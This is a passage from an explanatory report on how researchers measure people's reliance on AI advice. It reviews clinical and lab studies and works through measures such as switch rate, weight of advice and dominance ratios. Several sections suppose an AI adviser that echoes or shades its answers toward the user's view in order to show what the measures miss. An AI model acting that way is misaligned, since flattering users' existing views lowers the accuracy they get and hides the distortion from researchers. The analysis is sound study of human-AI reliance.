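Participants rated wrong recommendations an average of 0.77 points lower than right ones before receiving any feedback on them, so they had noticed some difference. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), compared with about 84% of the right ones.

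The two findings can be partly reconciled. In the researchers' statistical model, a less experienced nurse facing a fairly easy case would rate a right recommendation about 4.8 and a wrong one about 4.0, the midpoint of the scale. A nurse at the midpoint still has to click "accept" or "reject", so it isn't surprising that about half of such clicks go each way. But a researcher who had only the ratings would see trust falling when it should, and would not know that half of the wrong advice was accepted. This is true even though one of the three ratings asked about acting on the recommendation.

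Choudhury and colleagues didn't test whether individual nurses accepted advice they themselves distrusted, and the averages don't show it. The nurses were also making diagnoses, which is mostly doctors' work. None of them recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the advice. Some may have accepted a wrong recommendation because they would have reached the same conclusion. Participants had 45 seconds to respond in one of the two sets of cases, and the team counted 50 missing responses as rejections. Excluding these raises the acceptance of wrong advice slightly, to 52%.

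Other studies also found a weak link between trust and behaviour. In Küper and colleagues' study of dermatologists, reported trust explained about 6% of the variation in reliance. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's reliability but still followed its wrong instructions.

### Why do the results differ so much?

| Study | First judgment used in the result | Share of advice that was wrong | Result |
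|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | No | 12 of 40 | 20% to 46% accuracy with wrong advice, depending on experience |
| Rainey and colleagues | Yes | 9 of 21 | Accuracy fell 4.8 points with wrong advice |
| Küper and colleagues | Yes | 5 of 24 | 14% of right judgments abandoned for wrong advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | No | 3 of 6 in one group | 14 points lower than the group with sound advice |
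| Choudhury and colleagues | No | 11 of 21 | 50% of wrong advice accepted |

Experience explains only some of the variation. Less experienced radiologists and student radiographers were more easily misled than their seniors, and Choudhury and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the dermatologists' partly because they tested mostly nurses rather than specialists. But even the five very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions.

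Sánchez offers another hypothesis, which is untested. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the marked spot, but checking a written diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. This would help explain why AI improves cancer detection in large screening trials but did little to help the doctors in Goh's trial. It doesn't explain why the mammography and dermatology studies differed, since specialists in both looked at images and received a suggested classification.

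Participants also had different reasons to believe the advice. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row, while the dermatologists only read that their AI was 80% accurate. The answer format also matters, because a half-persuaded nurse had to accept or reject the whole recommendation, while a dermatologist could move a slider slightly without crossing the cutoff between decisions.

Whether people form their own judgment before seeing the advice may matter most. The dermatologists and radiographers had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, and the radiologists hadn't. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which people, including doctors, deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgment. If so, asking for a first judgment gives researchers the baseline they need but also makes people rely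 less on the advice. The low reliance among dermatologists may be a fair guide to clinics where doctors write down a diagnosis before opening the software, but it would be a poor guide to clinics where the AI's answer is already on the screen when they sit down.

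## How do advice experiments put a number on reliance?

Most researchers who study AI advice now ask people for a first judgment before showing them the advice. They usually use the *judge-advisor system*, which they trace to a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley. A person, called the judge, answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer, which may ignore the advice. The dermatologists who rated skin lesions on a slider worked this way, while the radiologists who read mammograms saw a suggestion from the start. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first judgment and four showed the advice immediately, with some doing both.

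The procedure assumes that the first judgment is what the person would have thought without the AI, which becomes a less safe assumption as the experiment goes on. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* by von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), 46 people used a screening tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. The team noticed that repeated use of the tool could influence the estimates people made before they saw its advice on a new patient. A first judgment made late in an experiment may therefore already contain some of the AI's influence, and comparing it with the final judgment won't reveal this.

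### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of final answers that match the advice. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, object that it ignores the person's first judgment, so someone who had already reached the AI's answer counts the same as someone the AI persuaded. The *switch rate* avoids this problem. It is calculated only from cases where the first judgment and the advice differed, and is the share of those in which the person switched to the advice.

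When answers are numbers, people can also move part of the way. Researchers then use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 40 coins, hears an adviser say 60, and settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. Staying at 40 gives 0, and adopting 60 gives 1. Overshooting the advice to 70 gives 1.5, and moving away from it to 35 gives −0.25. Many researchers, including Campagner and colleagues, use absolute values in the formula. A move to 35 then scores 0.25, the same as a move to 45, so the score doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it.

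The measure also becomes unstable when the first guess is close to the advice. If the advice is 60, a person who moves from 58 to 62 gets a weight of 2, even though the answer barely changed. If the first guess was 60, the formula divides by zero.

The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the adviser is relative to the person. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate final estimate gives the advice a weight equal to the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. For two equally good guessers, that is 0.5. If the person's typical error is twice the adviser's, the variance is four times as large, so the weight is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A weight of 0.5 can therefore be too high for a poor adviser or too low for a good one, and researchers can't tell which without knowing how accurate both parties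 are.

In a yes-or-no task, each disagreement has a weight of either 0 or 1, and the average over all disagreements is the switch rate.

### One hundred hotel reviews

A made-up example shows how the measures relate. A person judges whether each of 100 hotel reviews is genuine or fake, a task several of these experiments use. Working alone, the person gets 60 right. An adviser, whose errors are independent of the person's, gets 80 right. Both are therefore right on 48 reviews (60% of 80), only the person on 12, only the adviser on 32, and neither on 8.

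Each review has only two possible answers, so when the person and the adviser are both wrong, they have given the same answer. Counting those cases, they agree on 56 reviews and disagree on 44. Suppose the person keeps their answer whenever the adviser agrees. When they disagree, the person switches to the adviser's answer on 24 of the 32 reviews where the adviser is right and on 6 of the 12 where the adviser is wrong.

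| First judgment | Advice | Reviews | Final judgment right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | 48 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 78 |

The person ends up right on 78 reviews, 18 more than when working alone and 2 fewer than if they had copied the adviser every time. The switch rate is 30 out of 44, or 68%, but it combines 24 good decisions with 6 bad ones.

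*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures the two separately. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switched to the right answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right, here in 24 out of 32 cases, or 75%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person kept their answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong, here in 6 out of 12 cases, or 50%. Someone who always knew whom to believe would score 100% on both.

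| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | (56 + 30) / 100 | 86% |
| Switch rate | 30 / 44 | 68% |
| Average weight of advice where they disagreed | 30 / 44 | 0.68 |
| Relative AI reliance | 24 / 32 | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 / 12 | 50% |
| Wrong advice accepted | (8 + 6) / 20 | 70% |
| Right advice rejected | 8 / 80 | 10% |

Many researchers would report the 70% in the second-to-last row as the rate of over-reliance. It includes eight reviews on which the person had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. Without those, the person gave up a right answer for a wrong one six times. That could accurately be reported as 50% of the cases where it could happen, 14% of all disagreements (the denominator in one formula that Raees and Papangelis list), or 6% of all reviews.

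Researchers also disagree about when a rate becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three criteria from the literature. Under the first, people over-rely if they accept advice more often than the adviser is right. Our reviewer does, accepting 86% of the advice when 80% of it is right. Under the second, people over-rely if they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. Our reviewer doesn't, accepting 70% of the wrong advice and 90% of the right advice. Under the third, people over-rely if wrong advice overturns their right answers more often than right advice corrects their wrong ones. Our reviewer doesn't over-rely by this criterion either, since those rates are 50% and 75%. The first criterion seems the least useful, because someone who accepted all 100 pieces of advice would count as over-relying despite getting 80 reviews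 right, more than our reviewer did.

### Why both halves are needed

An experimenter can easily raise one of Schemmer and colleagues' two measures by making people more compliant. Someone who adopts all advice has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%, and someone who ignores all advice has the reverse. Someone who switches at random in 70% of disagreements scores about 70% and 30%. The two measures add up to 100% in all three cases, so a sum above 100% means that the person switched more readily when the advice was right than when it was wrong. Our reviewer's sum is 125%. Switching at random on 30 of the 44 disagreements would have left about 74 reviews right, about four fewer than the reviewer got right by choosing when to switch.

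Designers often add explanations in the hope that people will notice when the AI is wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that showed similar examples with explanations that pointed to features of the case. Relative AI reliance was higher with examples, meaning that people corrected more of their own mistakes. But relative self-reliance was lower than with no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6%, meaning that people also gave up more of their right answers. The experimenters could not establish whether examples helped on balance, although the first measure alone would have suggested that they did.

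*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations increased acceptance of right and wrong advice by similar amounts. If an AI is usually right, accepting its advice more often improves the overall score even if people get no better at spotting its errors.

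Both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave out cases where the person's first judgment matched the advice. Von Felten and colleagues explain that in these cases nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or just kept their own view. This removes 56 of the 100 reviews in our example, and an adviser that echoed the person would leave even fewer to score.

### Dominance ratios and the infected ear

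*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) proposed another set of measures, based on the idea that technology can dominate human judgment for better or worse. These measures use odds ratios, which are common in medical statistics.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Each eardrum was normal, acutely infected, or had fluid behind it. Participants saw each picture on a large screen for 30 seconds and answered on their phones. They then diagnosed the same pictures in a new order, with probabilities that appeared to come from an AI. The researchers had made up these probabilities to favour the right diagnosis on 18 pictures and a wrong one on three. Accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

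| First diagnosis | AI | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Right | Wrong | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 746 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

The first ratio, *technological impact*, compares the odds of an error before and after the advice. Participants made 1,985 errors and 3,454 correct diagnoses without the AI, and 1,615 errors and 3,824 correct diagnoses with it. Dividing the first odds by the second gives (1,985 / 3,454) / (1,615 / 3,824), or about 1.4. A ratio above 1 means errors became less common.

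The second ratio is called *automation bias*, though it is narrower than the general term. It concerns cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. Participants ended up wrong in 174 of these and stayed right in 148. Dividing each count by the rest of the 5,439 diagnoses gives a ratio of (174 / 5,265) / (148 / 5,291), or about 1.2.

The third measure, which Hedman and colleagues call *detrimental algorithmic aversion* and Campagner and colleagues call *self-anchoring bias*, does the same for cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. Participants stayed wrong in 746 of these cases and corrected themselves in 784, which gives 0.94.

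Our hotel reviewer would have a technological impact of 2.4, an automation bias of 1.0 and a self-anchoring bias of 0.28.

The last two ratios contain almost the same information as Schemmer and colleagues' measures. Automation bias is above 1 exactly when relative self-reliance is below 50%, and self-anchoring bias is above 1 exactly when relative AI reliance is below 50%. The ratios are easy to misread because 50% is not a meaningful threshold. On the three pictures with wrong suggestions, the accuracy of doctors with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56% to 36%. Hedman and colleagues wrote that incorrect suggestions had not misled this group, whose automation bias was 0.9, but that ratio means only that the doctors lost fewer than half of their right diagnoses.

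The table also gives a relative AI reliance of 51% (784 of 1,530) and a relative self-reliance of 46% (148 of 322). These add up to 97%, slightly less than the 100% that random switching would produce. The dermatologists in the earlier study switched far less often, with figures of 10% and 86%, but their sum was also just under 100%. Neither study shows any sign that people accepted right advice more readily than wrong advice. The doctors and students looking at eardrums improved anyway, because when only one of the two, person or AI, was right, it was the AI 83% of the time.

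That doesn't prove they were unable to judge the advice. The three pictures with wrong suggestions were harder. Participants' first diagnoses were right 41% of the time on those pictures, against 67% on the others, so they may have been less sure of their answers. They would also probably have abandoned some of the 174 diagnoses without the AI's advice. Even when a first diagnosis was right and the AI confirmed it, participants gave a wrong one the second time in 284 of 3,132 cases, or 9%. People who see the same picture twice sometimes change their minds, and presumably they do so more often when nothing has confirmed their first answer. To estimate how many of the 174 changed for this reason, the researchers would have needed a group that diagnosed the pictures twice without any AI.

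A third complication is that there are three possible diagnoses. A participant could start with one wrong diagnosis, see the AI suggest the other wrong one, and switch to it. The table would record the participant as wrong both times, so it would not show the AI's influence.

Campagner and colleagues applied the ratios, along with several new ones, to four medical studies with 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement between people and AI was as high as 81%. Yet among those reading MRI scans, the self-anchoring bias was 6.94, meaning they kept wrong first judgments several times as often as they corrected them after right advice. The team also proposed an *influence index* to separate influence from mere agreement. It subtracts the agreement before the advice from the agreement after it, and its highest value was 0.27, in the X-ray study.

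### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases?

Our hotel reviewer's results suggest both over-reliance, because the reviewer accepted half of the wrong advice that could do damage, and under-reliance, because the reviewer did worse than the adviser alone. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that contradictions like this arise because the usual definition mixes up following advice too often or too rarely with following it on the wrong occasions.

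To separate these problems, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first judgment and the AI's advice, and chooses which of the two answers to submit. This decision-maker doesn't know the truth, but knows how often each party is right in cases that look like this one. The framework then requires four scores:

- The *baseline* is the better of two simple policies: always submit the person's answer, or always submit the AI's.
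- The *benchmark* is what the rational decision-maker would score.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is what the rational decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The last is the real person's own score.

The *reliance loss* is the gap between the benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark, and the *discrimination loss* is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the person's score. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is the most that combining the two sources could add.

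For the hotel reviews, always following the adviser gives the baseline of 80 right. The benchmark depends on what the reviewer could have noticed. Suppose 30 of the 44 disagreements concern long reviews and the adviser is right on 28 of them, while the reviewer is right on 10 of the 14 that concern short reviews. The rational policy is then to follow the adviser on long reviews and keep one's own answer on short ones, which gives 48 + 28 + 10 = 86 right.

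This policy follows the adviser in 30 of 44 disagreements, as often as our reviewer did. The mis-reliant benchmark is therefore also 86, and the reliance loss is zero. The whole shortfall of 8 reviews is discrimination loss, which is 8 / 6 = 1.33 on Guo and colleagues' scale. The value exceeds 1 because the reviewer scored below the baseline. Telling this reviewer to trust the adviser less would be bad advice, but it would help them to learn that the adviser does poorly on short reviews.

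Someone who always followed the adviser would be over-relying by this definition, with a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. That person would still get 80 reviews right, two more than our reviewer, who relied at exactly the right rate. If neither review length nor anything else visible helped predict who was right, always following the adviser would be the rational policy, and our reviewer would be *under*-relying. Whether 30 switches out of 44 are too many depends on what a person could have known, which none of the simpler measures accounts for.

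Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations raised people's scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong, and the original team suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

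In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect use of their own judgments would have added little to the AI's score. Such an experiment can't show much about how well people combine their judgment with an AI's.

The third experiment gives evidence on whether asking people to judge first changes the reliance being measured. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought people's overall reliance closer to the right level without helping them choose when to rely on the AI.

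The benchmark is hard to estimate because nearly every law question or defendant is unique, which leaves researchers few similar cases for estimating how often each party is right. Guo and colleagues mostly calculated the benchmark from the same answers they were evaluating, which in effect lets the rational decision-maker see the outcome. They acknowledge that this gives an upper limit and report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases instead. I would still put more weight on which of the two losses was larger than on the exact size of either, because an inflated benchmark makes people look worse at discriminating than they are.

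Campagner and colleagues raise a different objection, that Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance covers adopting advice when it is right but not rejecting it when it is wrong. This is a fair criticism of the reliance level on its own, since our reviewer had a perfect rate but a mediocre score. It is less fair to the whole framework, because the discrimination loss increases each time a person accepts bad advice in place of good advice.

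### What researchers use, and what questionnaires add

Researchers use many measures of reliance and haven't settled on one. Raees and Papangelis sort the experiments in their review into three groups. Ten take what they call the *traditional* view and count how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice, whatever they first thought. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' measures, and two use the dominance approach. The most common measure, used in 16 experiments, is the accuracy of the final decision, which on its own doesn't show whether the advice had any effect.

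Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or online crowd workers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. Seven experiments used a simulated AI. Some interventions to improve reliance helped, some made it worse, and some had no clear effect. Because the experiments also differ in task, participants and measure, it is hard to know how much of this variation is due to the interventions themselves.

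Twenty of the experiments also included questionnaires. Eight asked how confident people were in their decisions, five used a standard scale for trust in automation, and four asked for a simple trust rating. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these answers can't show whether someone relies on an AI appropriately, and that adding them to behavioural measures doesn't necessarily improve predictions of reliance.

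Asking people how often they followed the advice, instead of how much they trusted it, would at best give us the agreement rate. Our reviewer could accurately report following the advice 86% of the time without knowing which 14 of those answers were wrong.

Every measure that separates good reliance from bad needs a known correct answer. Raees and Papangelis note that text from generative AI often has no single correct answer, and that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for it. The switch rate and the weight of advice would still work if people could state their view on a scale. If someone asked a chatbot whether to leave a job, a researcher could record a move from 40 to 50 on a scale of willingness to resign, but would have no way to tell whether the person should have moved 10 points, 20 or none.

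## What do these measures miss when the advice matches the user's view?

Most measures of reliance track how often, or how far, people move towards advice. When the advice matches what someone already thinks, they can't move towards it. If a person guesses that a jar holds 40 coins, hears the adviser say 40 and keeps the guess, the weight of advice is zero divided by zero. The switch rate and Schemmer and colleagues' two measures leave out matched cases because, as von Felten and colleagues pointed out, nobody can infer reliance from them.

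When the advice matches a user's first answer, it is hard to tell from that answer alone whether the advice had any effect. Someone who guesses 40, hears 40 and stays at 40 may have ignored the adviser, or may have been about to revise the guess until the adviser confirmed it. But leaving these cases out assumes that nothing important happens in them. Daniel, the homeowner who already favoured a new boiler, never switched to the chatbot's view, so these measures would not include him, even though he cancelled the engineer because of what the chatbot told him.

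Raees and Papangelis describe how the three main approaches classify every combination of first judgment, advice and final decision. In four of the eight combinations, the advice matches the user's first judgment.

| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
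| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

The dominance view has a name for every row, but its ratios for automation bias and self-anchoring bias compare only cases where the advice opposes the user's view. Cases where the two match affect those ratios only by adding to the total number of decisions.

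Leaving out matched cases also makes experiments longer. Von Felten and colleagues had each participant diagnose 120 fictitious patients, because only half of the eight combinations count towards Schemmer and colleagues' measures. They needed this many even though they had chosen the patients so that the tool's advice was wrong about half of them.

### An adviser that echoes half the time

The made-up hotel reviewer can show how much these measures miss. Working alone, this person judges 60 of 100 reviews correctly, and an independent adviser judges 80 correctly. Now suppose the adviser sees the person's first judgment and repeats it on a random half of the reviews, giving its own answer on the rest. Repeating the judgment changes the advice only where the two would have disagreed, so half of the 44 disagreements become agreements.

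| First judgment | Advice | Reviews with the honest adviser | Reviews with the echoing adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | 54 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 16 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 24 |

The adviser is now right on 70 reviews instead of 80. The adviser and the person are both wrong three times as often, because on 16 reviews the adviser had the right answer but repeated the person's mistake.

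Suppose the reviewer treats advice as before, keeping their answer when the adviser agrees. When the adviser disagrees, they switch in three-quarters of the cases where the adviser is right and half of the cases where it is wrong.

| Measure | Honest adviser | Echoing adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Final judgments right | 78 | 69 |
| Agreement rate | 86% | 93% |
| Switch rate | 68% | 68% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 75% |
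| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 70% | 90% |
| Right advice rejected | 10% | 6% |

The reviewer gets nine fewer reviews right because the echoing removes 12 corrections that honest advice would have produced and prevents only 3 changes for the worse. Yet the switch rate and both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures are unchanged, and none of the 24 shared mistakes counts as over-reliance under them. The two measures also become less precise. Only six cases remain in which the reviewer was right and the adviser wrong, so a single different decision would change relative self-reliance by 17 percentage points.

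Guo and colleagues' more elaborate method doesn't detect the problem either. Suppose, as before, that the adviser is much better on long reviews than on short ones. Always following the echoing adviser gives 70 right answers, the rational decision-maker gets 73, and our reviewer gets 69. The discrimination loss is (73 − 69) / (73 − 70), or 1.33, the same as with the honest adviser. The method measures how well people use the advice they receive, and our reviewer uses it just as well as before.

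The traditional measure has an advantage here, because the share of wrong advice accepted does rise, from 70% to 90%. But the reviewer hasn't become more gullible, and a company that saw the 90% might train its staff in critical thinking when it should be fixing the assistant. The echoing also didn't cause all 24 mistakes. The honest adviser would have been wrong too on 8 of those reviews, and the reviewer would have rejected its right answer on 4 of the other 16.

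Campagner and colleagues' influence index subtracts agreement before the advice from agreement after it, which would make the echoing adviser seem the less influential of the two, at 0.15 against 0.30. But they also list a measure that keeps matched cases, the share of agreements between the AI and the first judgment that are "negative". If "negative" means that both were wrong, this share would rise from 14% to 31%. That is a useful warning sign, but it wouldn't prove that the adviser was mirroring anyone. An adviser that never saw the person's answers, but happened to get the same reviews wrong, could produce the same table.

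It is unclear whether the reviewer over-relied on the adviser in those 24 cases, since they would have been wrong on all of them without advice. They got 69 answers right overall, more than the 60 they would have managed alone, and did worse only in comparison with having an honest adviser. An adviser that echoed every first judgment would leave the person at 60, with an agreement rate of 100% and no disagreements from which to calculate anything else. Matched advice could lower the score below 60 only if it changed people in some other way, for instance by making them more confident or less likely to check.

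### Advice shaded towards the user

An assistant can also shift its advice only part of the way towards the user's view. Suppose a woman has invited 100 people to her wedding and guesses that 40 will come. A chatbot would estimate 70 if given only the guest list. When she mentions her guess, the chatbot says 55, and she orders 55 meals.

Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (55 − 40), or 1.0, when measured against the advice she saw, and (55 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 0.5, when measured against the honest estimate. She appears to have given up her own judgment completely by the first measure, but she moved only half the distance to the chatbot's own estimate. If 70 guests turn up, she will be 15 meals short.

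Shading can also remove much of the advice's effect without changing the recorded weight. If the woman always moves halfway towards whatever she hears, honest advice takes her to 55 and shaded advice to 47.5. A researcher who sees only the conversation calculates a weight of 0.5 in both cases. But with shaded advice, the woman moves only 7.5 of the 30 points between her guess and the honest estimate, a weight of 0.25.

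The weight of advice can be calculated from the advice the user read, which shows how far she followed it, or from the adviser's independent estimate, which shows how far that estimate influenced her. Both calculations are legitimate, but an ordinary advice experiment records only what is needed for the first. The researcher can see the formula fail when the advice exactly matches the user's initial estimate, because it divides by zero, but advice shaded toward her view produces an ordinary-looking number that the researcher has no reason to suspect.

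Both examples also assume that someone recorded the user's first judgment, but in everyday use there may not be one. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which university students consulted ChatGPT-4 about quiz problems. Because students who are still learning may have no answer in mind when they ask, the team instead coded whether ChatGPT was right, whether its reply was relevant, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. This is sensible for a classroom, but a student who proposed a wrong answer and got ChatGPT to endorse it would be coded the same way as one who had no idea and copied ChatGPT's error.

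### Do people treat agreement as confirmation?

To find out whether matched advice affects people, researchers have to measure something other than switching. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measured how often people followed the advice. Its 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. All of them saw an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, and half also saw two verdicts that the model had produced separately, one from the photographs and one from the technical specifications. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether those two verdicts agreed or conflicted, which meant that agreement between them did not make the overall verdict more likely to be right.

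When the two verdicts agreed, showing them to participants raised the rate at which they followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference to either rate.

Some of the people who followed a verdict would have reached it alone, but we can't tell which ones because nobody recorded their first judgments. This gap matters less here than in most studies because the researchers assigned people to the two displays at random. The groups should have had similar opinions of the cars initially, so coincidental agreement can't easily explain a nine-point difference. The figures for overriding are less reliable, since they come from only eight cars with wrong verdicts in each category.

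On cars where the two verdicts agreed, showing them to participants raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, because participants followed the AI more often and it was right more often than they were. They had just as good a reason to follow the AI when the verdicts conflicted, but in those cases the display didn't lead them to do so.

In this experiment, the agreement was between two verdicts from one AI model, not between the AI and the user. Both verdicts came from the same knowledge and blind spots, so together they were weaker evidence than two independent opinions, but people overlooked this. They may make the same mistake when a chatbot mirrors their view, because the apparent second opinion comes partly from their own first one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also cites earlier research in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after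 hearing that only independent support should count.

### Psychologists and their own diagnoses

*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) directly examined the effect of advice that matches the user's view. Mental-health professionals and psychology students read written cases, along with assessments and triage recommendations (how urgently a patient needs care and of what kind) from a mock AI system. The study asked how far they trusted each recommendation and how likely they were to accept it, rather than counting switches. Participants trusted and accepted recommendations more readily when these matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were also more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgment.

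Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But the preference isn't necessarily a bias, because anyone with some skill should expect advice that matches their own answer to be right more often than advice that contradicts it. The honest hotel adviser is right 86% of the time when it agrees with our reviewer and 73% of the time when it disagrees, so the reviewer would be correct to find matching advice more believable.

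The echoing adviser's matched advice is right less often than its opposed advice (69% of the time versus 73%), because so much of it merely repeats the reviewer. Trusting matched advice more serves people well when the adviser is independent, but here it would lead them to favor the less accurate answers. Bashkirova and Krpan's participants may have been reasoning sensibly, since they had no reason to suspect that the system was mirroring them.

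Acceptance rates are also a weak substitute for measuring how often users switch to the AI's answer. A psychologist who accepts a recommendation that matches their own earlier conclusion hasn't changed their mind, so a high acceptance rate can't show whether the AI affected the diagnosis.

### Pathologists and nearby estimates

Numerical answers partly solve this problem, because advice can be close to a person's estimate without being identical. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, and an overestimate can lead to a false negative. The experts first worked alone, then estimated the same images again two weeks later with a prediction from a real AI model.

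Rosbach and colleagues first found that the closer a prediction was to an expert's earlier estimate, the closer the expert's final estimate was to the prediction. They recognised that this alone is little evidence that experts favour predictions close to their own view. Someone who always moves halfway towards advice will end up 5 points from a prediction that started 10 points away, and 15 points from one that started 30 away.

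They therefore calculated how much weight the experts gave to the AI's prediction and to their own earlier estimate. When the two were within 15 percentage points, and expert and AI had erred in the same direction, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's earlier estimate 0.25. When they were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. If the higher weight on nearby predictions reflects a real preference for nearby advice, shading an answer toward the user's guess would increase its influence as well as distort the arithmetic. The wedding chatbot's shaded answer of 55 was 15 points from the woman's guess, while the honest 70 was 30 points away, so she might also have taken the shaded answer more seriously.

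However, the team's selection of cases could have produced some of this difference. They analysed only final estimates that missed the true percentage by more than five points. An expert who adopted a distant but accurate AI prediction would therefore drop out of the analysis, while one who resisted it would stay in. The team kept nearby predictions only if they were also wrong by more than five points, so an expert who adopted one stayed in. This would make distant advice look less influential than it was.

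Rosbach and colleagues also calculated a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance a person moved from their first estimate by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. The average was 0.55 for nearby advice and 0.49 for distant advice. Suppose, though, that an expert says 40% in the first round and, ignoring the AI, says 46% two weeks later. If the AI had predicted 42%, the score would be 6 / (6 + 4), or 0.6. If it had predicted 70%, the score would be 6 / (6 + 24), or 0.2. Ordinary inconsistency can therefore look like a preference for nearby advice. When the advice matches the first estimate exactly, any movement scores 0.5, and no movement is again zero divided by zero. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much the experts' estimates ordinarily varied.

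Confidence may be a better substitute, because it can change when the answer doesn't. The experts rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each estimate. With AI advice, their confidence averaged 3.87 when the advice was close to their earlier, mistaken estimate and 3.24 when it was further away. We would expect this gap if people took agreement as reassurance, and it is worrying because all of these estimates were wrong. But the images may also have differed, since a deceptively simple one could mislead the expert and the AI in the same way while leaving the expert confident. The comparison uses only ratings from the round with AI. Comparing each one with the same expert's first-round rating of that image would have shown whether confidence had risen.

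Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second timer on half of the estimates in each round. They expected time pressure to make the experts stick to their earlier views, but average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55, and it seemed to matter less how close the advice was to the expert's own estimate. The researchers suggest that people in a hurry may accept a prediction whether or not it matches what they thought. But the evidence that closeness mattered less comes from the first, ambiguous analysis, and the same pattern would appear if the experts gave all advice somewhat more weight.

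### When the AI confirms a mistake

Rosbach and colleagues adopted the researcher Rikard Rosenbacke's definition of *false confirmation* as an error in which a wrong AI output reinforces a wrong human judgment. They report that in his study of medical professionals assessing the risk of recurring ear infections, almost no physicians revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it. These cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

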